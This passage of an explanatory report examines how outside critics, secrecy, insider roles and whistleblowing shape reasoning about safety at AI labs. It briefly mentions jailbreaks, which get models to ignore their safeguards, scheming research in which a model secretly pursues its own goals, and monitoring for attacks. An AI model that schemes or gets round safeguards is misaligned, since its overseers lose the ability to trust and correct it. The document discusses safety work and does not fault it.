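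Pressure from outside can improve reasoning inside a lab, because staff who know that competent outsiders will examine their safety claims have a reason to make claims they can defend. The essay suggests that this happened with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Outsiders kept finding and publicising them, which arguably led labs to prioritise the problem. Attacking models from outside might have done as much good as working on their defences from inside. But jailbreaks are embarrassing and easy to demonstrate. According to the essay, the public and officials will probably find disputes over more complicated safety claims harder to follow.

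Incentives also have limits as a way to improve thinking. Outsiders can probably get a lab to run a test by penalising it if it doesn't, but they can't make its staff curious about the result. A reader of the 2023 essay on pausing predicted that almost any company with a strong culture of responsibility would turn out to answer to government regulators. But the essay's author had heard from people who know about biological safety that laboratory staff find rules annoying when they seem to exist only to protect somebody from blame.

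### How secrecy weakens outside advice

The essay on outsiders quotes a warning that Daniel Ellsberg, the American defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave Henry Kissinger in 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter the White House. Ellsberg said that someone with access to secret information listens to an expert without it and wonders, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Answering that question every time is exhausting, so the official eventually stops trying to learn from outsiders and thinks only about what they should be led to believe.

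Suppose an outside adviser is right 80% of the time when no secret bears on the question, and 50% of the time when one does. If secrets bear on a quarter of the questions, the adviser is right 72.5% of the time overall. An insider who knows the secrets could ignore the advice on that quarter and use the rest, but one who has stopped listening also loses the good advice on the other three-quarters.

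An adviser who is honest and wants exactly what the lab wants may still be ignored for this reason. This differs from cheap talk, in which the listener distrusts the adviser's aims. Ellsberg was describing government officials, and nobody has measured how much lab staff discount advice from people who lack inside knowledge. But the gap in knowledge is growing. Mills's sources said the labs' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and some of the people debating the problem wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Outsiders who could test only public models would then be advising on systems that the lab's staff considered out of date.

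Outsiders can reduce the problem by saying which facts would change their minds. If an adviser says only "delay the release", the listener may assume that the adviser would think differently with better information. Someone who knows the lab's secret detection rate can make use of more specific advice, such as "delay the release unless your monitoring catches nine attacks in ten". An embedded evaluator is harder to dismiss, because the lab has already shown them much of what it knows.

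### Whether outsiders' arguments already get through

Outsiders' ideas have clearly reached the labs, which is the strongest evidence against a neat division of labour. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and wrote about AI that improves itself, now the central concern in *Pacing the Frontier*. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers say his writings helped them decide to join the field. The essay on outsiders also describes some forecasts as successful, including *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

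Lab staff can also hear an argument from friends, even if nobody at the lab reads the paper. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends or colleagues at a frontier lab or in the same office. But people who share friends and assumptions may also share mistakes. Critics of research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, have warned that a small, close-knit group writes most of it and may see what it expects to see.

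These successes mostly involve broad ideas that took years to spread and often reached people before they joined a lab. It is much harder to find an outside argument that changed a particular decision, such as when to release a model. Gao's guess also suggests that most of OpenAI's staff had not accepted the main argument, though Gao made that guess before the incidents of 2026. So outsiders can improve reasoning more than the essay's division of labour implies, but slowly. Even where staff already agree with outsiders, as Coxon says Anthropic's staff do, the race limits what that agreement can achieve.

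### The case for joining a lab

If insiders have the information and the leaders' attention, someone who wants a lab to reason better might do best by joining it. The essay on outsiders largely agrees. Its author guesses that insiders are between 3 and 100 times as productive as outsiders at reducing the risks from their own lab, because they have unpublished data, more computing power and permission to put a method into use. The range is so wide that the guess is useful mainly as a sign that insiders have an advantage. Joining should be most valuable where a lab wants to be careful but lacks people to do the work.

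An opponent of the AI race, who has co-written a book calling for a global ban, disagreed with the DeepMind researcher in their debate. The opponent argued that alignment researchers who think the situation is insane, but stay at a lab and never say so publicly, give politicians the impression that someone has it under control. The opponent thought governments would pay attention if these researchers all resigned together. The DeepMind researcher replied that a company could present other staff as its alignment researchers, since much ordinary training work aims to get models to do what people want. The researcher considered media appearances a small part of their own impact compared with research and influence on senior colleagues.

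They disagreed partly about what safety staff can achieve inside a lab, and testimony from other labs on this is mixed. Gao describes worried colleagues who felt sidelined and left, while Hubinger and Marks lead teams at Anthropic and can say alarming things in public. For a researcher deciding whether to join, a lab's general reputation probably matters less than which team they would be on, who would listen to that team and what they could say afterwards.

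*Let's have more partial insiders* describes a middle course, pointing out that a lab decides which privileges to reserve for employees and can offer outsiders some without the others. An outsider might have access to unreleased models, or regular conversations with leaders, without holding shares or giving up the right to criticise. METR's arrangement at Anthropic works roughly like this. The essay advises people who want such access to become the obvious expert on one narrow subject, start with a small joint project, and keep criticising the labs, because people tend to overestimate how much criticism will hurt them. METR's experience supports this last point, since it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's assessment of its own models and kept its desks there.

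### Who is missing

Almost everyone quoted here chose to speak, and nobody has yet published a survey of a representative sample of lab staff. The 2022 AI Impacts survey that Nolan cites covered machine learning researchers in general, and its typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has begun an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, of staff at six companies and plans to publish a report. The survey asks what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking up and how their employer responds when they do. People with a complaint may be more likely to take part, so the results should be better evidence of what kinds of obstacle staff face than of how common those obstacles are.

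Confidentiality agreements may prevent an employee who has seen a serious safety failure from describing it, so the public hears general warnings that it can't check. The open letter that current and former lab staff published in 2024 asked for a verifiably anonymous way to warn boards and regulators, a request that *Call on AI companies* repeats. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy that protects employees' right to raise issues, including about safety. But Transformer's earlier article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the company's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Staff who distrust a channel may not use it, so a lab can't conclude from a low number of complaints that it has few problems.

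People who see no problem are also missing from these accounts, and there may be many more of them. An engineer who thinks the safety process works well has little reason to call a reporter or write an essay, and a manager who quietly accepted good advice may never mention it. Staff in sales and customer support hardly appear, and neither do the Chinese labs. Some employees are surely silent because they are afraid. Gao explains the rest by saying that most people's jobs are just jobs, and they think more about their families, their pay and whether they like their colleagues.
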